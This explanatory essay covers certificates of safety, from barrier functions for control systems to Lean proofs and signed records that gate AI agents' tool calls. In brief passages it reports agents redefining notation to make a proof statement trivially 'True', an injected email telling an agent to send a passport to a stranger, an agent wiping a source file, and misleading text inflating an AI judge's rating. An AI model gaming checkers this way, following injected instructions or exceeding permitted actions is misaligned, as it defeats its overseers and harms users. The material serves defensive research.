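Suppose a heater moves the temperature t of a tank a tenth of the way toward 60 degrees every minute, so next(t) = 0.9t + 6. The tank starts between 15 and 25 degrees, and anything above 80 is unsafe. The function B(t) = t − 70 certifies that the tank stays safe. It is at most −45 at the start and more than 10 in every unsafe state, and if t is at most 70, the next temperature is at most 69. The same short formula proves safety for any length of operation.

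*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a stricter step condition, which limits how quickly B can approach 0:

```
B(next(x)) <= (1 - a) * B(x)     for some a between 0 and 1
```

The heater satisfies this with a = 0.1, because 0.9t − 64 is less than 0.9t − 63.

### The size of a polynomial barrier

Systems with more variables usually need a more complicated B, and polynomials are a common choice. A general polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n + d)! / (n! × d!) coefficients. For degree 4 this gives:

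| Variables | Coefficients | Size at 8 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,001 | 8 KB |
| 50 | 316,251 | 2.5 MB |

Five times as many variables require 316 times as many coefficients. The number of coefficients grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of variables when that number is large.

The certificate also has to show that the conditions hold for infinitely many states. One way is to write a polynomial as a sum of squares, which proves that it is never negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, and the checker only has to multiply this out. For a degree-4 polynomial, a symmetric matrix can describe the squares. The matrix has 2,211 independent entries for 10 variables and 879,801 (about 7 MB) for 50. The step condition may need a larger matrix, because substituting next(x) into B can raise the degree.

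*Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) compares methods for proving such conditions. On one system, the sum-of-squares method took 11 seconds at degree 2, and the SMT solver Z3 took 247 seconds. Both times include the search for a proof, so checking a finished certificate should be faster. Raising the degree to 4 increased the number of parameters in the sum-of-squares problem from 870 to 16,360, but the comparison includes no running time for degree 4.

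### Neural networks as barriers

A neural network can also serve as the barrier function B. For a robot arm with a flexible link, Z3 verified a small neural barrier with 153 stored parameters in 5.4 seconds, while the sum-of-squares method took 9.5 seconds for a polynomial barrier.

Proving the conditions takes longer as the network grows. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that certifying a network with two inputs took about four times as long when the number of units doubled from 32 to 64. The time grows roughly with Nᵈ, where N is the number of units and d the number of inputs. At that rate, doubling the units of a network with ten inputs would multiply the time by 1,024. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and the same units are active throughout each region. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification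 of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), listing these regions takes most of the computing time.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) computes bounds for a whole block of states at once and divides a block only when its bounds are too loose. This is much faster than an SMT solver and works for larger networks.

The barrier is often a small part of the certificate. The safety functions for controllers in the table above are neural barriers of this kind. The competition's versions have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, which take up at most 32 KB at eight bytes each. The shortened proofs that these barriers meet their conditions contain an average of 51,284 vectors, which would take up roughly 50 to 160 MB if stored in full, by the same estimate as for ACAS Xu.

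### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose certificates for AI systems that act in the world. Their design has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For the heater, the world model is next(t) = 0.9t + 6 and the specification is that t never exceeds 80. A certificate can also guarantee a limit on the probability of harm.

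The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has a research program based on this idea. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, in early 2024 the program originally aimed to show that frontier AI can deliver economic benefits in business- and safety-critical domains. One part of the program was to develop a general-purpose workflow for this, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists that part as cancelled.

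Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained the decision in an interview published by ARIA (2025). He expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary capabilities anyway, so a dedicated machine-learning team seemed much less valuable than before. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been selected.

Since May 2026 the program has concentrated on tools for formal modeling and proof and on applying them to cybersecurity, a change ARIA attributes to the rapid progress of frontier AI. ARIA also lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials as possible applications. Cybersecurity has a practical advantage for this approach because much of what the model has to describe is software with exact rules. The description can still be wrong, as the errors in formal specifications and runtimes showed.

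### Whether the world model is true

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols and can't give the same certainty about the physical world. He argues that many of the threats people worry about most involve systems too complex to model accurately, such as human bodies and societies. Even a good model would need detailed measurements of the system's current state, which are often unavailable.

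Dalrymple and colleagues' guarantee is relative to the model, so they don't claim certainty about the world. The model can allow a range of outcomes instead of predicting one exactly, as long as the range includes the real outcome. Suppose we know only that the heater's target is between 55 and 65 degrees. The next temperature is then at most 0.9t + 6.5, so if t is at most 70, the next temperature is at most 69.5. The same barrier works, and the certificate is hardly longer.

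If the heater might have a fault that moves the target to 100 degrees, the tank's temperature can eventually pass 80 degrees, and no valid certificate exists for a model that includes the fault. A model that leaves out the fault has a valid certificate, but the tank may still overheat. Someone has to inspect or test the heater, because checking the certificate again won't reveal the problem.

For human behavior or biology, a range wide enough to include everything that could happen may also include disasters, so the verifier could approve almost nothing. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for the broad threats that motivate much of the interest in guaranteed safety. It is weaker for a machine whose parts engineers can measure and test.

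Omissions in the model are more dangerous when an AI searches for plans that a checker will accept. If the model leaves out a side effect, the search may favor plans that cause it, because those plans look harmless in the model. Training an AI on a checker with a bug creates a similar problem.

Monitoring can catch some errors in the model. A controller could compare each temperature reading with the predicted maximum of 0.9t + 6.5 and switch off the heater if the reading is higher. This takes one multiplication, one addition and one comparison per minute. It works only if the sensor is accurate, the problem appears early enough and switching off is safe. Stopping a heater is usually easy, but an aircraft in flight needs a backup controller, which requires its own safety argument.

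The number of cases, variables and coefficients determines the size of a certificate. Engineers need measurements and tests to establish whether the model is accurate. When they add detail to try to make the model more accurate, the certificate grows, and the model may still omit a fault that matters. Widening the range of a few variables can cover more possibilities without making the certificate much longer, but some safe controllers will then fail the check.

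## Certificates for the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a program that books a hotel room or deletes a file. A certificate for one tool call can be far smaller than a certificate for the model that made it, because it only has to cover what the call might do, not how the model chose it.

In 2026 researchers proposed several systems for checking the calls that AI agents make. Some check each call against a policy that has already been proved sound, and others require the agent to send a proof with each call. Some only attach a signed record of who allowed the call and on what grounds, which is easy to produce but doesn't show that the call is safe.

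### Evaluating a policy

Suppose an agent has to book a hotel for three nights and may spend 2,000 euros. The operator could write this policy:

```
permit   one booking for each of the three nights
forbid   any booking above 600 euros
```

Under these rules, three nights cost at most 1,800 euros, so the agent stays within budget. Somebody has to make this argument only once. For each booking, the policy engine then checks that the night is not yet booked and that the price is at most 600 euros.

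*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) reports that Amazon used Lean to prove facts about its policy language, Cedar, such as that a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. Checking these proofs adds no delay to requests. In tests comparing Cedar's Lean model with its Rust version, evaluating a request took an average of 5 microseconds in Lean and 7 in Rust. The proofs are about Cedar itself, so customers still have to show that their own rules keep an agent within its budget.

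Rashie's own proposal is for trading agents at financial firms. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, for example that no trade may exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. An AI system called Aristotle translates the rule into Lean ahead of time. When the agent requests a trade, a gateway turns the request into a statement to prove. If the trade is worth $10 million and the firm has $80 million available, the limit is $8 million, and the statement is that 10 is at most 8. This statement has no proof, so the gateway blocks the trade.

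Rashie has the Lean kernel attempt the proof, but a kernel only checks proofs. Something else, such as Lean's automated command `grind`, has to produce a proof for every trade, which takes additional time. For a simple limit, comparing the two numbers directly would give the same answer. Someone could also trick Aristotle into translating a restricted action as a permitted one, and the kernel would accept it. Rashie suggests a fixed table that links each financial term to one Lean symbol.

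*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives each tool a precondition and a postcondition, written as yes-or-no tests in Lean. A gate evaluates the precondition before the action and the postcondition afterward, and the two evaluations together produce a Lean certificate for that step. The agent doesn't have to find a proof, because evaluating the tests is enough. The postcondition is checked too late to prevent an irreversible action, so the precondition has to catch any that are dangerous.

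In a test on a file system, Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions into the runs of an agent based on GPT-5. The gate blocked 12 of them, and a list of forbidden text patterns blocked five. Neither blocked any of six permitted actions that changed or deleted files. The six unsafe actions that got past the gate broke none of its rules, so even a proof that the gate enforces its rules would not have stopped them. Five were deletions within a limit of five, and the sixth moved a recently changed file, which the rule for moving files did not forbid.

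### One booking in Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a proof for every call. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency, whose AI agent arranges the trip. Three clauses must hold at all times: the agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent runs in a sandbox called the Airlock and can act only through it. The Airlock also holds the passport and a separate 300-euro payment for the agency.

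Suppose the agent wants to book Hotel Aurora for the first night, for up to 900 euros. It has committed nothing so far, and the hotel has a rating of 8. The Airlock forms the statement that the agent has to prove, which is roughly this:

```
In every state that fits what the agent can see,
book("Aurora", night 1, 900) has at least one possible outcome,
and in every possible outcome:
    committed total <= 2000
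    every booked hotel has a rating of at least 7
    the passport has gone only to the consulate
```

As in Necula's protocol, the checking side writes the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. The statement requires at least one outcome because, if the model of the booking tool described none for this call, it would be trivially true that every outcome obeys the clauses.

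In the paper's simplified session, the agent's proof is one line of Lean:

```
by intro r; cases r <;> decide
```

The script takes an arbitrary response `r` from the booking service, considers each possible kind of response, and proves each case by computation. If the booking fails without any commitment, the total is still 0. If it succeeds, the total is 900, which is below 2,000, and the rating of 8 is high enough. The Airlock accepts the proof and makes the booking.

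If the agent then tries to spend 1,200 euros on the second night, the total could come to 2,100 euros. The statement is false, so it has no proof. The Airlock makes no booking and returns an error message, and the agent can look for a cheaper room.

The Airlock also refuses calls that have nothing to do with the budget. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no rating yet. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger's address. In both cases the agent would have to prove something false, so the Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest or the malicious email. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock releases the 300 euros to the agency without asking the family.

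### Proof scripts and finished terms

The agent's script is only 30 characters long, but Lean has to elaborate it into a proof term before the kernel can check it. Ciliberto and colleagues don't specify where this elaboration happens. Their session shows an agent sending scripts, while their algorithm for the Airlock calls a kernel check and doesn't specify the format of the proof.

As with Lean libraries, sending scripts keeps certificates short but leaves the slow elaboration to the receiver, here the Airlock, which would also have to stop scripts that search for too long. If the agent's side sends the finished term instead, the Airlock needs only a checker. The kernel still has to do any computation the term leaves to it, such as the comparisons behind `decide`.

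A script could also redefine notation so that the Airlock's statement turns into "True", which the script can then prove. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, AI agents have already exploited a notation change like this in a system for submitting Lean proofs. The Airlock can prevent this by building the statement directly as a kernel expression, which doesn't depend on the notation in a submission.

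### When a policy is enough

Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the policy with the 600-euro cap rejects a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, although the total is only 1,900. With a proof for each call, the agent can book these rooms.

A better policy would also allow them, for example by keeping a running total and forbidding any booking that would push it above 2,000. This takes one addition and one comparison, and the agent doesn't have to find a proof. A short program could check the other clauses of the travel contract too, so the example doesn't show a need for separate proofs.

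Proofs are more useful when no program can decide every case. Suppose an agent may run programs it has written, as long as they never change a protected file. No policy engine can correctly decide for every program whether it would change the file, so a safe engine must reject some harmless programs. The agent can still prove that one particular program is harmless. Ciliberto and colleagues prove more generally that if no algorithm can decide which calls are safe, every safe policy that a computer can evaluate rejects some safe calls.

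An agent can combine the two approaches. If someone has proved a policy safe, the agent can use that theorem as a lemma, and the certificate for a call only has to show that the policy returns "yes" for it. This is another use of reflection, so the certificate is short and checking it takes little more work than evaluating the policy. If the policy rejects an unusual call, the agent can still look for a separate proof that the call is safe.

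### Plans with many steps

Several harmless actions can add up to a forbidden one. *No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) gives the example of a rule that allows at most five queries to a protected database within a certain time. Checking each query separately will let a sixth one through. Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi propose certifying the whole planned sequence of actions, or trace, before the first one runs. The system then has to confirm that the agent follows the plan, and halt, undo or escalate if it doesn't.

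A counter is enough to enforce a simple limit. If the recorded state includes the number of queries so far, the checker can confirm before each query that this number is less than five. Koomullil's gate limits deletions this way, and the travel contract keeps a running total. Checking the whole plan is more useful when early steps are hard to undo. An agent that checks one step at a time could stay within budget and still end up with a flight it can't cancel and no affordable room.

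AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026) summarizes a talk in which Erik Meijer also argues for checking a plan before it runs. While Meijer was preparing the slides, Claude Code wiped the contents of one of his source files. In the article's small Lean example, the plan is to read that file and report its length, and the policy forbids deleting files.

```
read the file, and call whatever it contains "contents"
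report the length of contents
```

The proof has to cover every possible content of the file. It can do this in one step by treating `contents` as arbitrary text, so it doesn't get longer for longer files. However, it shows only that the plan contains no deletion. The plan could still read files that should stay private, and a faulty program carrying it out could still delete something.

Branches multiply the cases that a proof about a plan may have to cover, as in packet filters. A plan that reads ten files and takes one of two actions after each, depending on the content, has 1,024 possible paths. An agent that proves each action safe just before taking it needs only ten proofs for those actions. A lemma showing that both actions are always safe would shorten the proof for the whole plan, but such a lemma may not exist if their safety depends on earlier steps.

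In ClauZ3, a system by normalform-ai, the agent attaches a claim rather than a proof to its plan. The plan is a Python program, and the claim might be that it sends email only to Bob. The receiver's prover checks that the program matches the claim. The certificate is only as long as the claim, but the receiver has to search for a proof. It also has to trust more code, because the prover relies on the SMT solver Z3.

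### Signed records

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) uses "proof" to mean evidence that an auditor can replay. A certificate in this system records the proposed action, who or what approved it, the agent's assumptions and the result. It also records whether an approval could have stopped the action, since some agent platforms report actions only after they have happened.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each action against a policy and signs its decision. A recorder adds the decision to a chain of entries, each containing a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. In tests, the validator rejected every record that had altered entries or included actions that had bypassed the gateway. It would not detect an action that leaves no entry, so only one component may hold the credentials needed to act, and that component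 must obtain a signed entry before it changes anything.

Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that if a contract authorizes harmful actions, harmful runs will pass their check. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a similar guarantee, in which secure hardware signs a statement that a particular safety filter ran before an agent's response. The signature prevents a company from falsely claiming to use the filter, but the filter may still have made the wrong decision.

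### Reported sizes and times

| Proposal | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar, cited by Rashie | 5 µs in Lean, 7 µs in Rust | Average time to evaluate one access request in tests |
| Rashie's trading gateway | none of its own | Uses Cedar's 5 µs as its estimate |
| Ciliberto and colleagues | none | Lists search and checking times as future measurements |
| Koomullil | about 10 s | Building the Lean code for all 22 kinds of certificate, with Mathlib already built |
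| Liu Yanglet and colleagues | none | Proposes a framework and a research agenda |
| Wang | 0.35 ms on average, 0.72 ms at the 99th percentile | Running time of the governance layer on 96 test actions |
| Rhodes and Kang | about 2.7 ms | Time added to one tool call by the policy decision and the signed record |
| Rhodes and Kang | 1.1 KB | Compressed record of a run with eight events |

None of these times is for checking a logical proof supplied by an agent. Cedar's 5 microseconds is the time to run a compiled function, while Rashie's gateway would have to turn each trade into a statement, find a proof and check it. The figures from Wang and from Rhodes and Kang are for making and recording decisions.

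The closest measurement of proof checking comes from Linux, where the verified checker Keel checks most certificates in 12 to 13 microseconds. Those certificates are about machine-word arithmetic and use a format made for it. A general Lean proof about a booking may take longer to check, but nobody has published a measurement.

### Checking 10,000 actions a day

Whether checking is practical depends mostly on what the receiver has to repeat for every action. The table gives the total checking time for 10,000 actions a day, using times measured in other settings.

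| Work for each action | Time per action | Time for 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Check a certificate of about 5 KB with Keel | 55 µs | 0.55 seconds |
| Make and sign a decision, as in Rhodes and Kang's test | 2.7 ms | 27 seconds |
| Load Mathlib from disk | 1.5 s | 4.2 hours |
| Recheck all of Mathlib with the fastest checker | 63 s | 7.3 days |

In the last row, a day's actions take more than a week to check. Eight checkers would have to run continuously to keep up, and each action would still be delayed by about a minute. Checking the library only once avoids this.

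Storing 10,000 certificates of 5.4 KB each takes 54 MB. If each certificate included an export of all of Mathlib, storing them would take 59 TB.

Signed records are small if they leave out what the agent has read. Rhodes and Kang estimate that 10,000 runs a day produce about 330 MB of compressed records in 30 days. Replaying a decision also requires the documents and tool responses that led to it, which can add ten to a hundred times as much, for a total of about 3 to 33 GB.

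### What makes these certificates grow

A certificate for one payment can be very short if the payment tool comes with a lemma that it never charges more than the stated limit, including fees. The agent then only has to prove that the committed total plus this limit is within the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues propose packaging tools with such lemmas so that many contracts can reuse them.

**Hidden information.** A proof has to hold in every state that fits what the agent can see. If the agent can't tell which of ten earlier payments went through, a proof that treats each combination separately has 1,024 cases. The travel contract avoids this by counting commitments instead of charges. The Airlock records the full amount of a payment before contacting the payment provider, and the provider never charges more than that, so the agent can work with a single known total. But the agent may be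 unable to use part of its budget. In the ledger that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, entries never shrink, so a failed payment of 900 euros still counts as 900.

**Many possible outcomes.** The script for the hotel booking covers each kind of response separately. This works for a few kinds of response, but a tool that returns three codes with ten values each has 1,000 possible responses. They don't need to be listed if one bound, such as a maximum charge, holds for all of them. The model of the tool also has to include what can happen during the call, such as a price change or a payment that is still in progress. As with the heater, a model that leaves out a possible outcome can make an unsafe action look safe.

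**Other agents.** If two agents share a budget, each has to account for what the other might spend between the check and the payment. *Agent Contracts* (2026) uses the rule that the resources given to subtasks can't exceed those of the parent task. An agent with 2,000 euros could give one helper 1,200 for hotels and another 800 for flights. Each helper then only has to prove that it stays within its own share, but neither can use money the other doesn't need. Ciliberto and colleagues cover only a single agent and leave shared resources to a second paper.

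### Finding a proof before it expires

The agent has to find each proof while prices, bills and deadlines change. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, the Airlock regularly publishes a numbered view of the current state. Between the agent's calls, the Airlock runs control steps, in which it waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. The agent states which view its proof is based on and how many control steps the proof allows for. The proof must show that the call is still safe after any number of control steps up to that limit. If the Airlock passes the limit before the check is finished, it doesn't run the call.

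They illustrate the control steps with a contract for cloud computing. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the bill is 700 and rises by at most 10 a minute, and stopping all jobs takes up to 5 minutes. The contract always has to keep enough money in reserve to pay for the shutdown. The agent now wants to start jobs that would raise the maximum rate to 40 euros a minute. If it takes m minutes to find and check a proof, the condition is:

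```
700 + 10*m + 5*40 <= 1000
```

This holds for up to ten minutes. If the agent requests a rate of 50 instead, it has only five minutes. Requesting a lower rate gives the agent more time to find a proof.

A longer limit makes the statement stronger because the proof must cover more possible changes. With a steady rate, this adds only one term to the inequality. If messages can arrive or bookings can change in the meantime, the proof may need many more cases.

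Each accepted proof allows one call, and the next request has to refer to a view published after that call. The agent can therefore prepare lemmas in advance, but it can't finish a series of proofs that way. If each search takes three seconds, 20 calls require at least a minute of searching.

No algorithm can find a proof for every true statement of this kind. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest handling routine arithmetic with Lean's automatic commands and passing harder statements to a specialized AI prover. If the search for a proof fails, the Airlock still keeps the contract within its clauses, but the agent may be unable to finish the job. They want future tests to report completed tasks along with violations and rejected calls, because otherwise a system that rejects everything would get a perfect safety score.

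A proof that takes very long to check mainly hurts the agent that sent it. The Airlock checks proofs in a separate process while it continues its control steps, and a new request cancels the old check. The receiver still needs a memory limit.

### Requirements that no formula captures

No formula defines whether a hotel is suitable for a family, so both parties to the travel contract agree in advance on an "expert", here an AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock records the model's rating, and the agent's proof only has to show that the recorded number is at least 7. When the agent asks for a better rating of the hotel that pays the commission, it gets the same 5 again.

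The certificate is short because it doesn't have to justify the rating. Someone could write a hotel description that misleads the expert into giving an inflated rating, and a proof based on that rating would still be valid. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the expert on misleading examples before signing, and specifying what evidence it may see.

Other designers also leave such judgments outside the proof. Koomullil's certificates list the judgments they depend on, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing, so an auditor can see which ones to question. Liu Yanglet and colleagues let the certifier pass unclear cases to a person. Human review could take hours, so this is practical only if such cases are rare or not urgent.

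The contract itself can also be wrong. A travel contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. An agent could then book a useless trip and still prove that it met every clause. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest having another AI system search a draft contract for outcomes like this and show them to the parties, who can add the missing clause before they sign.
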